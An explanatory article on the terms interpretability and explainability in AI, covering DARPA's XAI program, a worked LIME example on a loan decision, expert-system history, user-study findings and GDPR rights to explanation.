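# Interpretability and explainability in AI: the DARPA XAI program and the dispute over two terms

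## What a transparent model and a post-hoc explanation are

Researchers, funders and lawmakers use the terms "interpretability" and "explainability" for the ways people come to understand an artificial intelligence system and its decisions. Neither term has an agreed definition. Some writers treat them as synonyms. Others use "interpretable" for a model that a person can read directly, and "explainable" for a model that nobody can read but that comes with an account of its outputs. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that interpretability had "no formal technical meaning", although many papers claimed it for their models. The choice of word affects what gets funded, what gets built and what the law requires. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) chose "explainable" for the research program it announced in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence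 (XAI)* (2016), and invited teams to bid for funding under that name. A bank that must give its customers an "explanation" may be able to keep a model that it could not use if it were required to use an "interpretable" one.

A loan application can illustrate what the two sides mean. Mitros and Mac Namee (2018) point out in *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* that a refused applicant wants to know why, either to do better next time or to challenge the decision. The numbers in the example below are invented.

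### A loan decided by three rules

An applicant earns 2,000 euros a month and pays 900 euros of it, or 45 percent, towards existing debts. She missed one payment in the past year and started her current job eight months ago. The lender uses a decision list, a series of if-then rules in a fixed order in which the first rule that fits settles the case:

1. If the applicant missed three or more payments in the past year, refuse.
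2. Otherwise, if debt payments exceed 40 percent of income, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

A clerk can apply this list by hand. Rule 1 does not fit the applicant but rule 2 does, so the clerk refuses the loan. The list is a transparent model, which means a person can read and follow its own computation. Many authors call such models inherently interpretable.

The applicant can see from the list exactly why the lender refused her. She can also see that debt payments of 800 euros or less, or an income of at least 2,250 euros, would have changed the outcome. Her one missed payment made no difference, because rule 1 applies only from three missed payments, and none of the rules involves her job. If she suspects a mistake, she can redo the arithmetic.

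However, the applicant can't tell from the list why the limit is 40 percent rather than 45, or whether people above it really default more often. If an algorithm picked the limit from past loans, the answers are in data the applicant has never seen. Readability also depends on the list's length. Three thousand rules would be harder to follow than three, even if each rule were just as plain.

Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression is a fairly readable method that gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability.

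### The same loan decided by a neural network

Suppose the lender replaces the list with a neural network, a model made of many thousands of numerical weights that a training procedure has adjusted to fit past loans. The network outputs a 0.70 probability of default for this applicant, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.50. The lender's engineers can look up every weight, but they cannot turn the long chain of multiplications into a reason for the refusal.

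Such a network is a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because it is secret. Secrecy can make any kind of model a black box. If the lender kept the three rules confidential, they would be a black box to the applicant but not to the clerk.

The lender can still offer her a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model or one of its outputs, produced after training by a separate method. One common type is the surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate a black box, either across all inputs or near one input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced what became the standard example of a local surrogate, LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"). "Model-agnostic" means that the method works with any model, because it only requires feeding in inputs and recording the outputs.

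The original LIME paper covers text and images. The public software also has a version for tables of data such as loan applications, and a lender would need that version. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) analyses it.

The procedure first redescribes the application in terms a person can understand. By default, the software sorts the values of each numerical feature into bins, usually quarters of the training data, as *LimeOut* (2020) describes. The applicant might fall into the bins "debt payments above 36 percent of income", "at least one missed payment" and "less than two years in current job". Each of these bins becomes a yes-or-no variable, which is 1 for any application in that bin and 0 for any other.

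The software next perturbs the input by making up applications that differ from hers. For each feature, it picks a bin at random, with equal chances, and draws a value from within that bin. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 samples per explanation in their experiments. Eight are enough here because three yes-or-no variables have only eight combinations.

The software then runs the network on every made-up application and records the output. It also gives each one a weight according to how close it is to the real application. The weight is

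π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the made-up application z and the real one, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. In the example, each changed feature adds 1 to D², and σ is such that every change halves the weight.

Finally, the software fits a linear model g, one that multiplies each yes-or-no variable by a coefficient and adds up the results. It chooses the coefficients that make the weighted error as small as possible:

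error = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the network's output for a made-up application, and z′ is the same application in yes-or-no form. Mistakes on applications close to the applicant's real one count more than mistakes on those far from it. The table lists all eight applications, with the real one in the first row.

| Debt above 36% | Missed payment | Under two years in job | Network's output | Weight | Linear model's output |
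|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.70 | 1 | 0.67 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.64 | 1/2 | 0.61 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.36 | 1/2 | 0.43 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.30 | 1/2 | 0.37 |
| yes | no | no | 0.30 | 1/4 | 0.37 |
| no | yes | no | 0.24 | 1/4 | 0.31 |
| no | no | yes | 0.26 | 1/4 | 0.13 |
| no | no | no | 0.20 | 1/8 | 0.07 |

The best-fitting linear model starts at 0.07 and adds 0.30 for high debt, 0.24 for a missed payment and 0.06 for a short time in the job. These coefficients are the explanation. The lender can write to the applicant that her debts counted most against her, her missed payment nearly as much, and her new job only a little.

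With more features, the list could become too long to be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore add a penalty for complexity to the quantity that LIME minimises. In practice, the user sets a maximum number of features, and the software selects that many and fits coefficients only for those. With a maximum of two, the applicant's explanation would leave out her job.

### What the applicant does not learn from the surrogate

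The letter is useful to her, but it doesn't give a threshold at which the decision would change. The 36 percent figure is the edge of a bin in the training data, and the network's output may change at a quite different level. If she reduces her debt payments to 35 percent of her income, the decision may not change.

She also misses how her debts and her missed payment work together. Among applications with a short time in the job, high debt alone raises the network's output by 0.10, from 0.26 to 0.36, and a missed payment alone raises it by 0.04, but both together raise it by 0.44. Most of that increase comes from the combination. A linear model has no term for combinations, so the fitting procedure spreads the effect over two separate coefficients. The surrogate and the network still fall on the same side of 0.50 in all eight rows, so anyone who checked only the decisions would find perfect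 agreement.

This is why many researchers ask about faithfulness, which is how far an explanation matches what the model actually computes and not just its outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues aimed for something more modest that they called local fidelity, which means that the explanation should match how the model behaves near the input. They acknowledged that if the model is highly non-linear even there, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the samples and showing the user that figure too.

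LIME's creators also tested it on models whose important features were already known: small decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten features for any input. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those features. This is good evidence that it finds the features that matter, but weaker evidence that it shows how they combine. On the invented loan network, LIME would pass the same test by identifying all three features, even though it misses the interaction.

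For tabular data, sorting values into bins before sampling makes the made-up applications resemble applicants in general more than near neighbours of the real one, according to *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), although the weighting step corrects some of this. Drawing values from within the bins adds more randomness. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes that when an input lies at the edge of a bin, a small shift changes the coding of every sample. Other software packages use different bins or none, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* warns that they may behave differently as a result. The reasons in the applicant's letter therefore depend partly on software settings unrelated to the network that refused her.

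Local surrogates can still be very good at exposing a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After LIME marked the image regions behind the predictions, only three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The group was small, and the same students answered the questions twice with no comparison group, so a second look may account for part of the change, though it is unlikely to account for most of it.

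For images, a popular alternative to a list of coefficients is the saliency map, a picture marking the parts of an input that most affected a model's output. On a photograph of a wolf, it might highlight the snow. This shows where the important pixels are, but not how the model used them.

A lender might accept all these drawbacks because a network predicts defaults better than three rules do. Ribeiro and colleagues thought such trade-offs were common, and wrote that using interpretable models means giving up some flexibility, accuracy or efficiency. Whether that is generally true is part of the dispute.

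### Explanation before 2016

Programs that explained their own conclusions go back to the expert systems of the 1970s, which applied if-then rules taken from human specialists. The best-known is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, MYCIN prints the rule it is working on in English, beginning with the conditions it has already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the infection also did not start in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteria. The physician can type WHY again to move up the chain of reasoning, or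 HOW to find out where an earlier conclusion came from. If it came from the physician's own answer, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

The feature began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, who built MYCIN, had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and his colleagues realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN group's history, also mentions a later survey of 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations as the top requirement for a clinical consultation program. DARPA's 2016 list of earlier work on explainable systems began with a 1975 paper by Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan.

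MYCIN's answers were almost guaranteed to be faithful because the program printed the rules it was applying. Swartout's 1981 paper, *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, showed that this was not enough. It examined a program that advised doctors on doses of the heart drug digitalis. An English version of the program's code matched what the program did, but was full of record-keeping steps that would baffle a doctor. It also gave no medical reason for reducing a dose, because the program could do its job without one. Swartout compared this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder.

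His solution was to have a second program write the digitalis adviser from medical facts and general principles, and record how each step followed from them. The approach grew into a framework called Explainable Expert Systems, which Swartout, Paris and Moore, in *Explanations in knowledge systems*, describe as part of an earlier DARPA effort, the Strategic Computing Initiative. In the final report on that work, *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris attributed the trouble with ordinary expert systems to design decisions that builders never recorded. For the same reason, the applicant who wonders why the limit is 40 percent can understand the rule completely and still not know whether it is sensible.

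Statisticians and machine-learning researchers were meanwhile developing models that computers could learn from data and people could read. In 1984, Leo Breiman and colleagues published a standard method for growing decision trees, which sort cases through a series of branching questions. Ross Quinlan published C4.5, another widely used tree-growing method, in 1993. Rule lists like the lender's belong to the same family, and in 2015 Benjamin Letham, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues published a method for learning them from data and applied it to predicting strokes.

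Surrogate models predate LIME by about twenty years. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) treated extracting rules from a network as a learning problem in which the network supplies the answers. Their later algorithm TREPAN, presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, fits a decision tree to a whole network. It generates as many artificial cases as it needs, runs the network on each, and grows the tree where doing so is likely to increase agreement with the network most. TREPAN needs no access to the network's internal workings, and Craven and Shavlik wrote that it uses the network "as a black box".

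They defined fidelity as the percentage of test cases on which the tree and the network give the same classification. Across four datasets it ranged from 85.7 to 95.9 percent. On a heart-disease dataset the network classified 84.5 percent of cases correctly, the TREPAN tree 81.8 percent, and a C4.5 tree grown directly from the data 71.0 percent. The surrogate therefore predicted better than an ordinary readable tree, but it could not explain all of the network's classifications. On a DNA dataset, where fidelity was lowest, the tree and the network disagreed in about one case in seven, and in those cases the tree's reasons cannot be the network's.

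In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) coined the term "explainable artificial intelligence" and its abbreviation, XAI. They used it for a feature of Full Spectrum Command, a military training game in which US Army captains practise leading an infantry company through a simulated town. The software logs what its computer-controlled soldiers do. After a mission, the player can replay the action, click on a soldier and choose from a short menu of questions about that soldier's platoon. If the player asks about the platoon's mission, the soldier might reply that the platoon is clearing a building by first securing the perimeter and then assaulting. The software produces this answer by filling in a prepared sentence with details from the log.

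Van Lent and colleagues reported limits close to those Swartout had found. A player could not learn why the perimeter comes first, because the software contained the order of the steps but not the reason for it. The developers also removed explanations of what smaller units were doing, partly to keep players' attention on the platoons and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. In a 2003 evaluation, the Army asked soldiers about the game as a whole but did not test the explanations.

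When the term "explainable AI" was first used, programmers had written the soldiers' tasks by hand, and the program's answers came from a record of the steps it had actually taken. This had little to do with approximating a black box. DARPA revived the term after machine learning had largely replaced hand-written rules, when the most successful models no longer left a record that anyone could translate into English.

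### The positions in the dispute

DARPA's program used "explainable AI" for both transparent models and black boxes with post-hoc explanations. European lawyers disagree about how far data protection law gives people a right to explanation, a legal claim to the reasons for an automated decision about them or to the logic behind it. Lipton treats interpretability as the wider term and counts post-hoc explanation as one form of it. Rudin wants to keep interpretability and explainability separate, and argues for transparent models wherever a decision has high stakes. Surveys and standards give conflicting definitions. Some researchers doubt that a transparent model differs in kind from a black box with a post-hoc explanation, since a long enough rule list is as hard to follow as a neural network. People may also mostly use whichever word their own research community uses.

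## What DARPA meant by explainable AI

DARPA published its call for research proposals on 10 August 2016, and program manager David Gunning presented it to prospective bidders the next day. The agency had started planning in 2015, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The research ran from 2017 to 2021.

In the solicitation, DARPA described the lack of explanations as partly a result of AI's success. The early expert systems could explain themselves, but they cost too much to build and worked poorly in the real world. DARPA considered the machine-learning models that replaced them more effective but less explainable. It wanted techniques that would let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" these models, which includes knowing when to distrust them.

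### The user DARPA had in mind

DARPA built the program around an end user, someone who depends on an AI system's decisions, recommendations or actions and therefore needs to know the reasons for them. In one of its two examples, an algorithm searches a large body of data and recommends activity for investigation, and an intelligence analyst has to decide whether that activity deserves more time or is a false alarm. In the other, the test operator of a new autonomous system has to decide how to use it on future missions, including some that its designers did not anticipate.

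DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) specified that the user is an expert in the subject matter but not in machine learning. Developers did not have to tailor explanations to each user's expertise, but the system should convey how certain it was. A model that its developers can read may still mean nothing to an analyst, so readability alone was not enough for DARPA's purposes.

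DARPA wanted explanations to account for a system's individual decisions, convey its overall strengths and weaknesses, and give users a sense of how it would behave in future. It hoped that they might also help users correct the system's mistakes. A DARPA progress report from November 2017 illustrates the idea with two classifiers. The current one labels a picture as a cat, with a probability of 0.93, while the future one also lists the animal's fur, whiskers and claws and displays a further feature as an image. The illustration doesn't show whether the classifier used those features to reach its answer, and so whether the explanation is faithful.

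DARPA divided the work into three challenges:

1. Produce more explainable models.
2. Design the explanation interface, DARPA's term for the part of a system that presents explanations to its user.
3. Understand the psychology of explanation, including what makes an explanation effective.

Each development team had to take on both the model and the interface, while a separate team worked on the psychology.

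DARPA wanted users to be able to hold a dialogue with the interface and dig deeper into an explanation. It also wanted designers to consider the user's mental model, meaning the user's picture of how the system works. As a starting point, it cited a 2015 study by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, who worked out principles of explanation, then built and tested a prototype that explained a naive Bayes text classifier. This is a very simple model that treats each word in a text as a separate piece of evidence. DARPA wanted bidders to do the same for much more complex systems.

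Under these terms, even a transparent model needed an interface. A proposal based on the lender's three rules would also have needed, for example, software that shows the applicant which rule applied to her and answers her questions about what would have changed the outcome.

DARPA emphasized new models, but it also encouraged developers to cover existing machine-learning techniques, which a well-designed interface could make more explainable. Teams could therefore add explanations to a finished black-box model.

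### Deep explanation, interpretable models and model induction

To illustrate the range of possible approaches, DARPA described three strategies. Bidders could follow any of them, combine them or propose something completely different.

Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. Deep explanation means modifying it so that the networks learn features that are easier to explain or learn to generate explanations. Developers might choose the training data, the arrangement of layers or the training procedure to achieve this. DARPA cited Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2014 found a way to visualise the layers of an image-recognition network. It also cited methods for matching parts of a network with concepts, such as the objects in a scene.

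Another option was to train a second network to explain the first one's decisions. One example in the 2017 progress report reads "This is a Downy Woodpecker because it is a black and white bird" and also mentions the red spot on its crown. DARPA noted in the solicitation that a second network might generate explanations without explicitly identifying the features the original network used. An explanation could therefore describe the bird accurately without giving the actual reason for the classification.

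For interpretable models, DARPA asked for alternative techniques that learn "more structured, interpretable, or causal models". Its first example was Bayesian Rule Lists, the method by Letham, Rudin and colleagues for learning lists like the lender's. Its other examples included richer models, such as Bayesian Program Learning, which represents a concept as a small program, and stochastic grammars, which describe how a scene or activity breaks down into parts. DARPA called these techniques "inherently more explainable" and considered them worth pursuing even if they performed less well.

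Model induction means experimenting with any existing model as a black box to infer an approximate model that people can understand. DARPA's example was LIME, the local surrogate method. DARPA suggested that researchers might go further and use "story generation" to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. In everyday speech, to rationalize is to make up a reason afterwards, and DARPA did not say that the story had to match the model's computation.

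Generated stories and rule lists are very different, but DARPA counted both as explainable AI. "Explainable" was therefore its wider term and covered transparent models, while "interpretable" referred to one route to explainability. "Explainable AI" in the 2016 documents does not mean only post-hoc explanation, which is a later usage.

### Why DARPA chose the word

Three years later, Gunning and Aha explained the name in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019). They wrote that DARPA could have used "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent", but chose "explainable" because it reflected the goal of making AI systems more understandable to people through effective explanations. The name also reflected the team's interest in the psychology of explanation, which social scientists had already studied extensively.

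Both reasons concern the people who receive explanations, and neither depends on whether the model is a black box. Gunning and Aha also concluded from the early expert systems that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. Swartout had reached much the same conclusion about the digitalis adviser. If they are right, even a transparent model needs further explanation, which is a good reason to prefer the wider word. But Gunning and Aha wrote after the program had started, so their article is weaker evidence of why DARPA chose the name.

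Later the same year, Gunning, Stefik and colleagues (2019), in *XAI*, related the two words in a similar way. In their account, a fully interpretable model gives a full and completely transparent explanation, while saliency maps, measures of each variable's importance and local approximations like LIME's give partial ones. A transparent model is therefore the best case of explainable AI rather than an alternative to it.

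The scheme is loose, because Gunning and colleagues also held that the definitions of interpretability and explainability depend on the domain. It covers explanations that leave something out but has no category for wrong ones, such as those from a TREPAN tree in cases where the tree and its network disagree. The article mentions fidelity only as one of several qualities that designers have to balance.

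### The 11 developer teams

In its slides for bidders, DARPA said it expected to fund about 8 to 12 development teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million each per year. It chose 11 teams, seven led by universities and four by companies or research institutes. If the awards stayed within the expected funding range, the teams together cost $8.8 million to $22 million a year.

DARPA set two problem areas. In data analytics, a system classifies events in material such as video, images and text, as it might for an intelligence analyst. In autonomy, a system learns to control a simulated vehicle or play a game, usually by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards through trial and error). Five teams worked only on analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both.

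The table sorts the teams by whether they built transparent models, explained black boxes or did both. Gunning and Aha describe each team's work but do not sort it this way. Six placements follow fairly directly from their descriptions, and the five marked with an asterisk are judgements.

| Team | What it worked on | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| UT Dallas | Probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees | Transparent models |
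| UCLA* | Graphs that break scenes and plans into parts, using features from neural networks | Transparent models |
| UC Berkeley | Networks with an understandable structure, and additional networks that explain other networks | Both |
| Carnegie Mellon | Inherently explainable reinforcement learning, and methods for explaining existing black boxes | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | Causal models inferred from experiments on a trained system | Explained black boxes |
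| Texas A&M | Deep models for prediction, with simpler models to explain them | Explained black boxes |
| Rutgers | Selection of the examples that best explain a model's conclusions | Explained black boxes |
| Oregon State* | Hand-written programs that leave some choices to neural networks, and further networks that explain those choices | Explained black boxes |
| PARC* | Readable strategies that match what a neural network has learned | Explained black boxes |
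| SRI International* | Networks that focus on parts of their input, with visual evidence and written justifications | Explained black boxes |
| Raytheon BBN* | Networks with labelled neurons, and explanations in words, pictures and examples | Explained black boxes |

UCLA's graphs show how a conclusion follows from its parts, but the system recognises those parts with opaque neural networks. Oregon State's systems instead place neural networks inside readable code. A programmer writes the code but leaves certain choices open, and training fills each gap with a network that Gunning and Aha call "inherently unexplainable". To explain these networks, the team trains another network to pick out a small number of features behind each choice, and human experts name those features.

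PARC's readable strategies are essentially surrogates, but the system alternates between learning and explaining, so it is not a method applied only after training. SRI's networks are even harder to classify. They use attention mechanisms, which give more weight to some parts of the input than to others. Attention is part of the model's own computation, so a display of it is not purely post-hoc, but most of the network remains unreadable. Raytheon BBN's labelled neurons are hard to classify for a similar reason.

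A reader could reasonably move SRI and Raytheon BBN to "both", but nine of the 11 teams would still have spent at least part of their effort explaining black boxes. DARPA's 2017 headings show a similar emphasis. Six teams appear under deep explanation: Berkeley, SRI, Raytheon BBN, Oregon State, Charles River and PARC. Charles River also appears under model induction, along with Rutgers. UT Dallas has the clearest alternative, a class of interpretable models that DARPA described as "non-deep learning".

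DARPA's definition included transparent models, but most of the work it funded was about understanding neural networks. This probably helped give "explainable AI" its narrower meaning.

### The psychology team

Robert Hoffman led the team working on the psychology of explanation. Its members came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), the company MacroCognition and Michigan Technological University. One of them, William Clancey, had worked on MYCIN's explanations decades earlier.

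The team reviewed research in psychology and the philosophy of science, drew up criteria for a good explanation, and collected cases in which people explain complex systems to themselves or others. Gunning and Aha present the resulting model of explanation, in which the user receives an explanation and revises their mental model of the system. A better mental model lets the user perform better with the system. Appropriate trust replaces the user's initial trust or mistrust, and the user learns when to rely on the system.

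Evaluators can test each of these steps separately, which is useful because a failure at one step may not show up at another. For example, an explanation can completely satisfy a user and still leave them with a mistaken understanding of the system.

DARPA had also asked for a computational model to predict how effective an explanation would be. This proved too difficult, and the team delivered descriptive models instead.

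### The chart of performance against explainability

The program's best-known image is a chart that compares types of machine learning by how well they perform and how explainable they are. Gunning and colleagues trace the chart to slides that Gunning prepared for a workshop at IJCAI-16, an AI conference. DARPA presented it to bidders the day after the solicitation came out, though it is not among the solicitation's six figures.

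In the bidders' version, the vertical axis is prediction accuracy and the horizontal axis is explainability. Deep learning is at the accurate but unexplainable end, and decision trees are at the explainable but less accurate end. The chart also includes random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees, and several types of statistical and graphical model. Gunning then laid the three strategies over the chart to show the program's goal of making models more explainable while still performing well.

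DARPA labelled the chart's explainability ratings "notional", meaning they illustrate an idea and were not measured. The chart names no datasets and gives no method for scoring how explainable a decision tree or a neural network is. It therefore shows a trade-off that DARPA assumed when it designed the program, and isn't evidence that the trade-off exists.

The wording of that assumption softened over time. DARPA wrote in the solicitation that there "is an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, though it said the best-performing methods are only "often" the least explainable. Gunning and Aha wrote that there "seems to be" a tension, and Gunning and colleagues wrote that there "may be" a conflict.

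The assumption that more accurate models are usually less explainable justified the range of projects. DARPA wanted future developers to be able to choose a more explainable form of deep learning if they needed the highest accuracy, or an interpretable model if they needed the most explainability. But if a rule list predicts as well as a neural network on some problem, a developer has little reason to use the network and explain it afterwards. Rudin later criticized the chart on these grounds.

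### How DARPA planned to test explanations

The Naval Research Laboratory, where Aha worked, ran the evaluation. In the first phase, which lasted 18 months, each team tested its system on problems of its own choosing. DARPA planned to use the remaining 30 months to compare the systems on common problems, but later chose a wider variety of problems instead.

Gunning and Aha argued that nobody can measure the effectiveness of an explanation by examining the model alone, because it depends on how much the explanation helps a person. The program therefore needed experiments with human users. These had four conditions:

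1. **Without explanation:** people use the XAI system for a task, but the system gives them no explanations.
2. **With explanation:** the system explains every recommendation, decision and action.
3. **Partial explanation:** the system leaves out some parts of its explanations.
4. **Control:** people use a state-of-the-art system that is not explainable.

The first two conditions use the same underlying system, so comparing them shows what the explanations contribute. The partial condition helps identify which parts of an explanation make the difference. The control matters because a team may have changed the model itself to make it explainable. If people do worse with the XAI system without explanations than with the control, those changes may have made the system less useful, and the explanations have to make up for the loss.

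Evaluators recorded how accurate each model was, and used five measures of how effective its explanations were:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | How well the explanation meets set criteria for a good explanation |
| Explanation satisfaction | How complete, useful, accurate and satisfying users say it is |
| Mental model understanding | Whether users understand the system and can predict what it will do in new situations |
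| User task performance | How well users do the task that the system supports |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | Whether users know when to trust the system and when not to |

The list DARPA showed bidders in 2016 did not include explanation goodness as a separate measure, but it offered "extra credit" for correctability, which meant helping users identify and correct the system's errors.

None of the five measures, as Gunning and Aha define them, directly tests faithfulness. Users rate how accurate an explanation seems, but they usually can't check it against the model's computation. The test of mental models comes closest, since someone with a badly wrong picture of a system should have trouble predicting what it will do. But an applicant who memorised the loan surrogate's coefficients would predict all eight decisions correctly without knowing about the interaction that the surrogate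 leaves out.

### What the user studies found

By 2021, about 12,700 people had taken part in the program's user studies, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, who succeeded Gunning as program manager. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 or so did the experiments on their own, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

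Turek reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions. Explanations improved users' work only when the task was hard enough. They helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. They could also hinder users, because interpreting them takes mental effort. Results on some measures changed over time.

These findings are plausible and fit DARPA's original examples. An analyst sorting through false alarms benefits most from an explanation that exposes a bad recommendation, and may lose time reading explanations of good ones. But the finding that people prefer explanations is the least informative, since people can like an explanation that misleads them or makes no difference to their work.

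The summary also omits effect sizes and the number of studies supporting each finding. The 12,700 participants were spread across experiments with different systems, tasks and kinds of explanation, so the total reflects the program's effort, not the strength of any one result. About 85 percent of them took part without supervision, whereas DARPA's intended user was a domain expert. Turek's slide cites a May 2019 report on the first round of evaluations, so some of the findings may come from early in the program.

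Turek does not separate transparent models from black boxes with explanations, which is the most important gap for the dispute over terms. It is therefore unclear from the results which of the two helped users more. The finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong could hold for both or for only one.

In one study, Rutgers worked with GE Healthcare on a system that detects a collapsed lung in medical images and explains its decision by showing similar examples it has learned from. Turek reports that radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than the condition itself. This suggests that they had a good mental model of the algorithm, though the slide includes no comparison with radiologists who saw no examples.

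Carnegie Mellon built a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, which an attacker has trained to make mistakes when a hidden trigger appears in the input. A person using the tool did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020. Its users would be people who check or repair AI systems, whereas DARPA had started with analysts and operators. By 2021, Turek's list of people who need explanations also included developers, policymakers and regulators.

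Berkeley worked on self-driving cars that accept written advice from their users. Being able to give advice increased users' trust significantly more than explanations alone did. Explanation is therefore only one way to gain trust, and more trust is good only if the car is trustworthy.

### Oregon State's experiments

Dodge, Anderson and colleagues on the Oregon State team gave a much more detailed account of their work in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*. In their experiment, 124 people without AI training watched a program play a simple strategy game. The program controlled a tank in the middle of the map and chose which of four areas to attack. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted its choice, then saw what it did and received an explanation. At the end of the two-hour session, they wrote how they thought the program worked.

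One group got no explanations, one saw saliency maps showing what the AI system focused on, one saw bar charts of the predicted rewards for each possible action, and one saw both. Only the group that saw both described the system significantly better than the group with no explanations. The bar charts helped people predict the system's next move more than the saliency maps did. However, success varied widely from one decision to the next in every group, and there was no evidence that people improved with practice.

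This experiment had mixed results. Explanations improved people's mental models of the program, but people still could not predict it reliably. Dodge and colleagues concluded that no single type of explanation was best. They suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the program because the program itself did not work from one.

The team therefore built a different program for another game. Before choosing an action, it predicts how the game will develop after each possible one and searches through the resulting tree of futures. Dodge and colleagues regard the full tree as a sound and complete explanation of each decision, which brings the program closer to a transparent model. But the tree is too large for people to take in, so the interface shows only part of it. The tree also shows which predictions and scores led to a choice, but not how the program's learned components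 arrived at them.

In a study of 22 students, the 11 who saw the tree made 48 comments about the program's reasoning that drew on the explanations, while the 11 who saw explanations without a view of the future made 20. The sample was small, and the count measures how often students used the explanations, not how well they understood the program.

The researchers noticed that participants also had to invent a way of using the explanations. They adapted the after-action review, a procedure that the US Army devised in the 1970s for learning from exercises. Users state what they think should happen, watch what does happen, and then explain why. In a later experiment, all the participants had the same explanations but only some followed the procedure. Those who did found significantly more of the program's reasoning flaws and raised fewer false alarms. How much an explanation helped therefore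 depended partly on how people used it, which a comparison between types of model would not show.

### Explanations that made a classifier more accurate

The program also produced some evidence against a simple trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Berkeley developed a technique called Guided Zoom for telling apart very similar things, such as variants of the same aircraft. After an image classifier makes a prediction, Guided Zoom uses an algorithm originally intended for explanation to find the evidence in the image behind that prediction. It then compares this evidence with the evidence the classifier relied on in training. If the two do not match, it can correct the prediction.

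Turek reports that accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on photographs of birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 percent on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft. These gains are modest, but they mean 11 to 15 percent fewer errors.

Guided Zoom shows that a technique designed for explanation can improve a black box, but not that it makes the black box easier to understand, because the technique uses the evidence automatically and nobody has to look at it. The figures compare a neural network only with an improved version of itself. To test the trade-off on DARPA's chart, researchers would have to compare the network with a transparent model on the same photographs and measure how well people understood each.

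## The legal right to an explanation

DARPA wanted explanations for people who use AI systems in their work, while European data protection law protects the people affected by decisions, such as a refused loan applicant. The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 27 April 2016, less than four months before DARPA published its solicitation, and the regulation has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers personal data processed with any kind of model, so the applicant can rely on it whether the lender uses three rules or a neural network.

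### What the data protection regulation provides

Under the GDPR, the data subject is the person the data is about, and the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process it. In the loan example, the applicant is the data subject and the lender is the controller.

Article 22 gives data subjects the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant state her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The article does not list an explanation among these safeguards.

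The right to an explanation of a decision appears only in Recital 71 of the GDPR. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs in which EU legislators give their reasons for a law. Courts use them to interpret the law's articles, but a recital cannot create a right on its own.

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR come closest to a binding right to an explanation. They entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and about those decisions' significance and likely consequences for them. The EU's 1995 data protection directive, which predates the term "explainable AI", already gave people a right to know "the logic involved" in such decisions.

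The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) quotes all these provisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), its main judgment on what they mean for credit scoring. For the loan applicant, they work as follows:

| Provision | Binding? | When it applies | What the applicant can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Yes | When the lender obtains her data | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
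| Article 15 | Yes | When she asks | The same information, and access to her data |
| Article 22(3) | Yes | When the lender decides automatically | Human intervention, and a chance to state her view and contest the decision |
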